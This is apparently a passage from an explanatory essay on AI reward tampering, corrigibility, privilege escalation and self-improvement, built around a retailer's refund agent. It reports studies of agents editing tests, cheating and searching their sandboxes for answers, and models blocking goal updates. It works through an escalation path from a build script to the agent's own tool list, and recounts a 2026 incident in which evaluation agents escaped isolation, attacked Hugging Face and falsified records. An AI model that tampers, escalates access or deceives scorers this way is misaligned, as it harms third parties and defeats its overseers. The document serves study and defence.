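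With ten steps left, tampering yields more total reward whenever the inflated reward is above 10/9, or about 1.11, per step, which is far below 5. Catching the agent quickly may not deter it. If the engineer restored the old program after a single inflated step and the agent went back to work, it would still collect 5 + 8 = 13, more than the 10 it would get without tampering. She would also need to take away the gains. If discovery left the agent with nothing, she would have to catch it with a probability *p* of more than about 78%, so that its expected reward from tampering, 45 × (1 − *p*), fell below 10.

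### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed when tampering is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent has reason to do because it leads to more reward. They drew diagrams of which variables can affect which others. If no path leads from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward it is maximising, the agent has no such reason to change the function. If there is a path, the agent might have that reason, but does not necessarily.

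Their running example is a small grid of squares with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. A user standing on one square corrects it if the agent passes by. Two other squares let the agent flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. Different designs lead to very different behaviour:

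- A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function but ignores how a correction would change its later actions doesn't avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.
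- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows the correction is trustworthy.

These results depend on some easily overlooked assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can see the reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate, which is similar to Omohundro's example of adding a desire for revenge. In their 2019 analysis, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent receives rewards while it is in use. A language-model agent with fixed weights usually receives none. It may get test results as text, but whether it pursues good results the way the agents in that analysis pursue reward depends on its training.

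An agent can also corrupt the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stop driving. In the retailer's case, the agent could fill the set of graded conversations with easy ones without touching the scoring program. Everitt and colleagues consider a reward based on what the agent itself believes has happened. An agent that knows the conversations are fake would gain no reward from them, but this works only if the reward function can correctly read the agent's beliefs.

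They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward to keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer agents with no reason to tamper with it. Even with such agents, someone still has to specify the right reward.

### The cost of stable goals

An agent that refuses to tamper with its reward may also resist correction. Suppose the retailer has been scoring the agent on how many refund cases it closes, and the engineer wants to score it on how many it decides correctly instead. Over the next ten steps, the agent would close ten cases if the measure stayed the same, but only six if it changed. If the agent could block the update by spending one step, it would close nine. It judges these outcomes by its current goal of closing cases, so it blocks the update for the same reason that it left the scoring program alone.

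An agent that ignores how the update would affect its later actions expects to close ten cases if it does nothing and nine if it blocks the update, so it does nothing. It is much like the ignorant agent of 2016. Ignoring these effects was a defect in that agent because it could lead the agent to damage itself by accident, but it is useful when people want to correct an agent. In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for people to be able to change it.

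An agent that learns the intended goal from people avoids this dilemma in principle, but it might press them too hard for information or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

An agent could also become hard to correct without preferring its current goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. If correction tends to lower the learner's measured performance, edits selected for performance may gradually reduce the weight it gives to correction. For example, if each of five edits halved that weight, a correction would have about 3% of its original effect, but the agent could still pass all its usual tests.

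Wang and colleagues call this *structural incorrigibility*. They support the idea with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have found it in deployed systems. But when Shao and colleagues tried to restore a model's lost safety through further training, they recovered very little of it, which suggests that engineers shouldn't assume they can correct a system later.

### Would an AI fear its own improvement?

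The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the standard argument that powerful AI with the wrong goals would threaten people, and applies it to AI systems that could improve themselves. He argues that most of these systems would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the system that made it.

Salib argues that an AI may find it hard to give its successor the same goal, because the goal people write into training often isn't the goal the system learns. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need before it opened the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on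 the same reward might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting, which would be a failure by the original's standards.

Copies might not be safe either. If an AI's goal is to maximise the number of clips it makes itself, each copy competes with it for metal.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is hardest. If so, AI would stop at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first. Other orders look more dangerous, but many of them require alignment to be easier than self-improvement, in which case people would probably have solved alignment already.

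**Small edits.** The argument works best for a system deciding whether to train a much more powerful successor, but many improvements are far smaller. SICA, a coding agent that works on its own code, built itself a tool for editing selected lines, and that tool seems unlikely to become its rival. Suppose an edit would make an agent 10% more effective but had some chance *p* of replacing its goal with a worthless one. The agent gains on average if 1.1 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so it should accept any risk below about 9%. An agent that could test the edit on a copy would face even less risk.

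Salib considers a low-risk improvement, faster hardware, and answers that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities. That is possible, but it isn't a general reason to refuse every small edit. Small edits aren't always harmless to an agent's goals, though. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, one good rating for an unreasonable refund led to a new rule about what to aim for.

**Indifference to survival.** An agent might not mind being replaced. Hao and Ho found that some models accepted shutdown much more readily when an identical deployment would take over. But an agent that is indifferent to its own survival could still have a reason to resist replacement, because a successor with different goals would not pursue what the original was trying to do. Salib grants that an AI might gladly accept a successor that shared its highest priorities.

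The agent's time horizon probably matters more. If the retailer's agent cares only about repairing the bot by Friday, it won't count anything the retrained model does next month as a reason against retraining. Such an agent has little reason to seek or avoid long-term improvement.

**Aligned successors.** Salib agrees that a system able to align its successors could improve itself safely, so for powerful systems the main question is whether they can do this. An AI has some advantages over people here, such as being able to compare its original and edited versions on any number of problems, as the models that edited their own weights did. But those tests measured mathematics, and a model can improve at mathematics while changing in ways the tests don't cover. To check that its learned goals had survived, an AI would have to understand them, and the interpretability tools for that don't exist.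 Salib's argument therefore describes fairly well what a realistic agent should do when it can't predict the effects of a change.

Salib's argument is less convincing as a forecast. He says that intentional self-improvement requires an AI to understand its goals, and that an AI with this understanding would also see the danger. He sets aside narrow systems that people use to improve AI, but many of the systems that now change themselves fall between those and the AI he describes. The 0.8-billion-weight model in Ling and colleagues' experiments raised its own mathematics score while giving nonsensical reasons for its edits. When Fan and colleagues asked four larger models to change weights that the models were told were their own, all four tried. An agent that can explain a danger may still not act on it, particularly if its training has rewarded it for doing what people ask.

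Salib's optimistic account also includes the worrying possibility that AIs might prevent people from building more powerful systems by corrupting research data, adding bugs and damaging hardware. AI progress might then slow down, but people would already have lost control over part of their own research.

### Models that alter their tests or look for the answer

A program can tamper with its own score without a sophisticated view of its future, as EURISKO did in the early 1980s. It came to give its highest rating to a rule that did nothing except assign itself part of the credit for other rules' successes. The programmers stopped this by moving some of the code into a section that the rules couldn't change.

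In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that learn mild forms of gaming go on to worse ones. They deliberately rewarded models for exploiting a series of flawed tasks, beginning with flattery. In rare cases, the trained models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do.

*EvilGenie* (2025) later tested ordinary coding agents on programming problems in an environment where they could edit the test files or write code that simply returned the expected answers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly cheated in this way, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. A language model judge was good at recognising clear cases, and extra hidden tests did little to improve detection.

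*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, an agent had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. Every model cheated at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often.

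The same study gives some evidence about the cause. It compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The training raised the rate of cheating in all four, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without coding and roughly quadrupled in the coding ones, a rise of 301%. The models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to treat passing the check as the goal.

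*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects. Gui had removed the later versions that contained the fixes, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Typically, a model began by working honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for the later fix. Some went on to search the underlying storage and finally the rest of the computer, including parts of the sandbox that contained them. The models could not have changed any tests, so this is evidence of searching for a shortcut rather than of reward tampering.

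Gui found that such attempts were rare on the easier problems. Some models continued even after they recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark. Gui interprets the attempts as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer had leaked, which fits the rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured. But Gui observed finished models and didn't vary their training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

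### A motive or a means

An agent that edits a test may want a higher score as an end in itself, or it may only be trying to finish the task. The edited file looks the same either way. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat only when the commands show what the agent was trying to do. Its reviewers may use the agent's stated reasoning as support but never require it, because models differ in how much reasoning they reveal. This is a sensible way to count cheating, but it establishes only what an action was for, such as altering a checker, and not why the agent wanted the higher score.

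Researchers can learn more about why an agent tampers by changing the situation. An agent that tampers only to finish its task should stop when there is an easy honest route, while one that cares about its score or its own power should tamper anyway. By this standard, most of the evidence suggests that agents tamper to finish their tasks. The agents in Irregular's experiment proposed retraining less often when they had a clear way to fix the application. In Gui's study, the search for answers usually started after honest work had stalled. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes agents that find a weakness in the scoring while exploring their workspace for the task, although their instructions don't mention evaluation or oversight.

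One setting in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes closer to testing for self-interest. A model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. In one version, an email from a colleague recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself; in the other, it recommends replacing a different program's assistant. A model that hides the first email more often than the second is evidently treating its own replacement differently. This difference could still come from a learned habit of protecting the model's rating. The highest rates of cheating were in other settings, such as one where the model could reach a sales quota with invalid sales.

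In a 2026 incident in OpenAI's evaluations, more than 1,200 agents received tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve honestly, and they began to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, said that the agents also did many things for broad reasons, such as working to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group later. This behavior is harder to explain as a narrow attempt to finish a task. It resembles the general pursuit of capability that Omohundro predicted, but it grew out of an assigned task, and the agents were acquiring resources rather than rewriting their own goals.

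Which precautions will work depends partly on whether an agent values the reward itself or tampers with it as a means to something else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models cheated substantially less when they could say that they were unable to complete a task, or when their instructions explicitly ruled out the exploit, though neither measure eliminated the cheating. If an agent tampers because it is stuck, the retailer's engineer could give it a way to stop and ask for help. That would do little to restrain an agent that valued the reward itself, because it would have reason to tamper even when the honest work was going well.

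## How a narrow permission becomes a wide one

An agent that gets stuck may look for another way to finish its task, and what it finds depends on its permissions. These often let it do more than the person who granted them realised, because other programs with their own permissions act on what the agent produces. Langweg notes in *Information Security and Security Architecture* that researchers have worked on formal models of access since the 1970s. These models apply to an agent whatever its motives are.

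### Who may do what to which object

An *access matrix* is a table with a row for each *subject* (a user or program that can act) and a column for each *object* (anything a subject can act on). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, treats an entry as the answer to whether a subject has a particular right to an object. A program can be both a subject and an object, since other programs can run it.

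Suppose the retailer's engineer has taken back the fine-tuning tool but lets the agent edit the *build script*, the instructions for turning source code into a program that can run. A build service follows the script and passes the result to a deployment service, which copies it to the live machines. Part of the matrix might look like this:

| Subject | Build script | Deployment service | List of the agent's tools |
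|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read, write | None | Read |
| Build service | Read, run | Use | None |
| Deployment service | None | None | Read, write |
| Engineer | Read, write | Use | Read, write |

The agent's row looks harmless. The agent can see which tools it has but can't change the list, and it can't deploy anything.

The table also follows the principle of *least privilege*, under which each subject should have only the rights its job requires. The agent sometimes has to change the build script to complete a repair. The build service exists to deploy what it builds, and the deployment service has to replace configuration files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies the principle at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the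 agent may give it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The engineer could tighten several of these, but she has no obvious reason to, because she can justify every entry in the table.

### The confused deputy

The matrix shows which rights a program has, but not on whose behalf the program uses them. Norman Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

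Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program tricked or led into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Checking the compiler's permissions wouldn't have helped, because it was allowed to write to that file.

Surapani and colleagues describe an agent in the same position. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agent makes decisions that depend on its prompt and can vary from run to run. Its authority also comes through a chain of people and programs, and the attacker's request looks like ordinary email text rather than a command.

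An agent can also use another program as its deputy. The retailer's build service runs whatever script it finds. If the agent edits that script, the service will run the agent's changes with its own permission to deploy. This can happen without an attacker, and even if the agent doesn't intend to gain anything.

### Working out an agent's reach

An agent's *reach* is everything it can obtain by repeatedly using the permissions it has, including those it gains along the way. Let *P*₀ be the permissions it starts with, and let *F*(*P*) be *P* together with everything that one use of the permissions in *P* can add. Then

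*P*₁ = *F*(*P*₀), *P*₂ = *F*(*P*₁), *P*₃ = *F*(*P*₂), …

and the reach is the set at which this sequence stops growing. If there are only finitely many possible permissions, it has to stop, because the set never shrinks.

| Step | What the agent can now do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Edit the build script | The engineer granted this |
| 1 | Make the build service run commands of the agent's choice | The service runs the script |
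| 2 | Send a file of the agent's choice to the live machines | The build service may deploy |
| 3 | Replace the list of the agent's own tools | Deployment can overwrite that file |

Together, the grants let the agent choose its own tools, though no single grant permits this. When the scaffold next restarts, it will load the list that the agent wrote. The agent could, for example, put back the fine-tuning tool, which would work only if the scaffold still had a credential for it. This would be self-modification as well as escalation, since the new list would outlast the task.

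A program can find this path by starting with the agent's permissions, adding whatever they lead to, and repeating until nothing new turns up. This is quick if the engineer knows what each permission leads to and the connections stay fixed. Checking one cell at a time would miss the path, and even 20 permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to check by hand.

The calculation can exaggerate the danger because it assumes that the agent keeps everything it gains. If using one credential cancels another, the agent may never have both at once. The calculation also doesn't measure how likely the agent is to take the path. And if someone other than the agent has to approve each deployment, the agent can take the path only if that person approves a change they should have rejected.

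### Why no program can check every system

In the retailer's example, permissions lead to one another by fixed routes. Many systems also let subjects change the matrix itself, by sharing files, opening accounts or starting new programs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), modelled such a system as an access matrix plus a set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and then performs one or more of six basic operations: adding or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. For example, the following command lets the owner *s* of a file *f* give another subject *t* the right to read it:

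*share*(*s*, *t*, *f*): if *own* is in *A*[*s*, *f*], add *read* to *A*[*t*, *f*]

Here *A*[*s*, *f*] is the cell for subject *s* and object *f*. The "safety" problem is to determine whether a right can *leak*, meaning that some sequence of commands could give a subject a particular right to an object. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every access-control system, even under what they called "surprisingly weak assumptions".

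The proof, which Rothstein also presents, makes an access-control system imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that subject has over itself. The machine's instructions become commands that change the rights in a few cells. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

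One further right appears in the matrix when the machine stops, and only then. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. An algorithm that could always detect a leak could also determine whether any such machine will stop, so it can't exist.

### Systems that a program can check

Stricter rules can make the question answerable, but some restrictions that look helpful aren't enough. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable even in the *monotonic* case, where the rules never delete a right, subject or object.

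| Kind of system | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Commands that never delete anything | No |
| Commands that each perform only one basic operation | Yes |
| No new subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take far too long |
| The take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The 1976 paper's proof for commands with a single operation wrongly treated such systems as monotonic. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake and supplied a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

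If nothing can create a subject or object, the matrix has only finitely many possible states, so a program could in principle examine them all. But ten subjects, ten objects and three kinds of right allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so finding an answer by listing them may be impossible in practice.

The *take-grant* model is much easier to check. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in the same year as the general impossibility result. The model draws subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Its two main rules are:

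- *Take:* if *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has.
- *Grant:* if *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.

Subjects can also create new points and give up rights. In the retailer's case, the build service does what the script tells it, so the agent in effect has the take right over the build service, which has the same right over the deployment service. Applying the take rule once gives the agent control of the deployment service, and applying it again gives the agent the right to write to the file that lists its tools. The agent only directs a service that has this right, but it can still get the file changed.

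Researchers later looked for the boundary between the two results. In 1988 Ravi Sandhu showed that the question is decidable in a model that limits creation in two ways. A new subject can't start with more rights than its creator, and no chain of creation can lead back to the type of subject that started it. Both limits would make sense for agents that create other agents. Under the second, a coding agent could start a test-running agent, but the test-running agent couldn't start another coding agent.

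### What the theorem means for one deployment

The theorem concerns a method that would work on every system, so it doesn't imply that the retailer's system is unsafe or even hard to check. With a fixed set of accounts and simple rules, the engineer may get a definite answer in seconds. If the rules are too complicated, the engineer can still use a cautious checker that reports "safe" only when it finds a proof and treats every other case as unsafe. It will reject some harmless systems, which may be acceptable.

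The theorem rules out a product that can take any company's permissions and always determine correctly whether an agent could acquire a given right. A company that wants a guarantee has to limit its rules to a form that someone can analyse.

A leak in this technical sense also need not be harmful, as when an engineer shares her own file with a colleague. The useful question is usually whether a right can spread without help from people the company trusts, so an analyst would leave those people's deliberate acts out of the model.

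I think the bigger practical problem is that the matrix may not match the real system. It might omit a forgotten account, or a flaw in a program might allow something the matrix forbids. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They warn that such surveys may reflect commercial interests. Still, an organisation that can't trace what its agents have done probably can't list everything they could do.

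Surapani and colleagues think it is feasible to verify that authority only narrows as one agent passes it to another, and that every tool call in a simplified model of the workflow goes through a check. It is much harder to verify that a written permission matches what the person meant. Limiting what an agent can infer by combining information from several tools is hardest of all. An assistant that may read a calendar, a contact list and location data might work out a relationship that doesn't appear in any of them. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanism, which address this problem only partly or not at all.

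### Why general tools defeat a list of approved actions

A company might list the actions an agent may take and block everything else. This works only if each item is narrow, such as "look up an order". If an item is a tool that can do many things, approving the tool approves all of them.

A single permission to run commands covers every program on the machine and any program the agent can write. A list of permissions can allow this without mentioning a command line. For example, an agent that may edit test files and run the tests can run almost any code by putting it in a test. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting only which tools an agent can see leaves those tools with broad powers, because it doesn't check whether the arguments passed to them are safe.

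Package installation has the same effect, because an agent that installs a software package can then do whatever the package can do, and the person who wrote the list may never have heard of it. The supply of new tools is also growing quickly. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

An agent that can create other agents may get around limits on how much it does, as well as limits on what it does. Suppose the retailer allows its agent 100 commands per task. If the agent can start ten others with the same allowance, together they can run 1,100 commands. The new agents may also get more authority than their part of the job requires. According to Surapani and colleagues, a second agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform runs with the permissions of a general role, rather than a narrower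 set of the permissions the user delegated to the first.

The same review discusses agents that modify themselves by installing plugins, connecting to new tool servers, editing their own prompts, starting unlisted sub-agents or loading newly fine-tuned models. The company approves one configuration, but a different one may make the next call under the same "agent" entry in the access matrix. An engineer may have granted command-line access because the agent always asked before running anything risky. If retraining removes that habit, as Irregular's experiment suggests it could, the agent still has the access but no longer asks first.

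Surapani and colleagues add that this makes prompt injection more dangerous. An injected instruction normally causes one unauthorised action, but if it leads an agent to extend itself, it can widen what the agent can do for the rest of the session. They base this argument on how such systems work and don't measure how often it happens.

Human programmers also have command lines and install packages all day, and companies rely on their judgement and on being able to sack them. The risk from an agent depends on what it can affect through its tools, which a list of those tools doesn't show. A command line on an isolated machine with no credentials lets an agent affect very little, provided that the isolation works, while a single narrow tool may let it affect a great deal if it can edit the wrong file.

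### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that coordinated their cheating in OpenAI's 2026 evaluations also escaped the machines meant to isolate them. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is known comes from two accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

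The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To succeed, an agent has to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran internally.

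OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. What the agents could reach grew in four steps:

| What the agents started with | What they gained | Did it take a software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to install packages | A shared message board | No |
| The package service's own internet connection | Access to the public internet | Yes |
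| Login credentials that other people had left exposed online | Use of Hugging Face accounts | No, but nobody had authorised it |
| Those accounts | Hugging Face's production systems | Yes |

According to METR, the message board required only the ordinary permission to install packages. OpenAI had considered the agents separately and isolated each one, but they all used the same package service, where one agent could leave something for another to read. The package service then became a confused deputy. It had an internet connection for fetching software, and the agents got it to use that connection for them.

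Someone calculating the agents' reach from their written permissions could have found the message board, but not the other paths, which depended on previously unknown flaws and on strangers' credentials. To find those, they would have had to assume that the package service might fail and work out what the agents could then reach.

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week, and roughly 700 of the agents that used it took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines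 in less than 13 hours. Separately, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July.

The confirmed harm was smaller than that access might suggest. The agents copied some private evaluation data into public datasets and proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code that never reached its products. Earlier agent activity had also disabled OpenAI's package service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

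### What remains disputed

The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. It didn't, so the information they sought by breaking into Hugging Face's systems wouldn't have improved their scores.

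It is also unclear whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and scaffold it uses for ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which was not running during the original tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards.

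METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. The two organisations agreed on the questions in advance, but OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although that model had powered most of the other agents. In around 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, an agent had falsified the record of what it ran. The cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

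Legal responsibility is unsettled too. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The case is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure, according to the article.

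### Escalation outward, and the word "rogue"

The agents in the incident escalated by gaining access to other machines, accounts and data, but they didn't retrain themselves or rewrite their standing instructions. The agents that falsified records came closest to self-modification, because they had interfered with the software that carried out their own tool calls. But they did this within a single run to deceive a scorer, not to make a lasting change to themselves.

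Access to outside systems could still lead back to the agent. The retailer's build script and deployment service are both outside the agent, but the agent can reach its own tools through them. An agent with administrator access to a company's research machines might find a similar path to its weights or training code, depending on what those machines can access.

The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, some of it probably impossible, and a shared service let them pool their efforts. Many headlines called them "rogue", which suggests machines that have turned against their makers to pursue their own plans. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argues that the word unhelpfully treats software as a person and hides the more important issues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* likewise argues that the roughly 17,600 recovered actions "do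 not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

However, describing the incident as only a badly configured network would be equally misleading. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. Moody concedes that it is hard to describe some of what they did without using words for human behaviour. Permissions and software flaws explain how the agents could get into Hugging Face, but not which agents tried. OpenAI quotes several that read the message board, judged the attack to be wrong and refused to take part.

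## Whether self-made changes compound, and when control is lost

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to more and more machines, but their models did not improve. An agent that improves itself could use the improvement to make its next change. How far that process goes depends on whether each gain is larger or smaller than the one before.

### A simple model of compounding

Suppose the retailer's agent makes a change to itself that raises some measure of its ability by *g* points, and each later round of changes yields *r* times the gain of the last. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

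*G*ₙ = *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

The second form works for any *r* except 1, when the total is just *ng*. With a first gain of 5 points:

| *r* | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total if the rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 32.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 79.7 | No limit |

These cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second gain is 4.5 points if *r* is 0.9 and 5.5 points if it is 1.1, a difference of one point, while SICA's 50-task test had a standard error of about seven points. In the five generations of weight edits that Zhang and Li recorded, *r* would have been about 0.4, then 0.2, then 7, then 0, which is too erratic to extrapolate with any confidence.

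A score out of 100 is also a poor measure of whether improvements compound. An agent that starts at 50 can gain at most 50 points, so its gains on the test will shrink even if its ability is growing faster and faster.

The model gives the gain per round, but people mostly care about the gain per month. If each gain is 10% larger than the last but each round takes 20% longer, the gain per month falls by about 8% from one round to the next. If rounds get shorter instead, the gain per month grows faster than the gain per round.

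### What determines r

A better agent may think of better changes, but it still needs computing power to test them. Cotra's blog post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple formula from economics in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Research output is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is labour, including work done by AI, and *C* is computing power. If an improvement gives a company four times as much labour but no more computing power, its research output only doubles.

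Easy improvements also run out. SICA, for example, could gain only once from building itself a tool to edit selected lines. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

The quality of the tests matters because an agent builds on whatever changes pass them. Suppose each round's gain would be 1.3 times the last, but harmful changes that the tests miss cancel a fifth of the new gain. Then *r* is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the gains slowly compound. If the missed changes cancel a quarter, *r* is 0.975, and the gains fade. A flawed test can also make *r* look higher than it is, as when a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its own test.

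Finally, a change has to help the system make further changes. The edits that made Ling and colleagues' small model better at mathematics didn't noticeably help it make the next ones.

### A ceiling for systems that rewrite only their scaffold

An agent that can edit its scaffold but not its weights always runs on the same model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, worked out what this implies for repeated self-improvement. They describe the system as *S* = (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the frozen weights and *C* is the scaffold, and they score the quality of its work, *V*, from 0 to 1. Their result needs two assumptions:

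- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent is able to make, even though the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, and so become able to check fixes that it couldn't check before.
- For any given weights there is a highest quality, *V*\*(*W*), that the agent can't exceed with any scaffold the model is able to build.

If *η*ₜ is the gain in round *t* and *V*₀ is the starting quality, then

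*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *V*\*(*W*) − *V*₀

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. For instance, if quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, at most six rounds can each improve it by 0.05 or more. To get past the ceiling, someone has to change the weights or the model's design.

However, the gains can grow at first. Gains of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 also add up to 0.3, and each is twice the last. An engineer who knew that the weights were frozen might expect slow, steady progress and instead see four rounds with *r* equal to 2. For this reason, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

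The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. A proof checker verified the algebra but, as the researchers acknowledge, couldn't verify the assumptions. The result also doesn't show how high the ceiling is, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's large gains from scaffold changes alone suggest that it can be well above where an agent starts. A scaffold can also call other models, as SICA's did, so the limit may depend on more than one set of weights. If the scaffold can start a fine-tuning job and load the result, the weights are no longer frozen and the ceiling can move.

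The evidence from real agents is suggestive at best. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, in 1,650 runs. The gain per round shrank towards zero, but the problems left over in each round were also fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved change to the next, and the same was true of 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a direct test, which would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run it.

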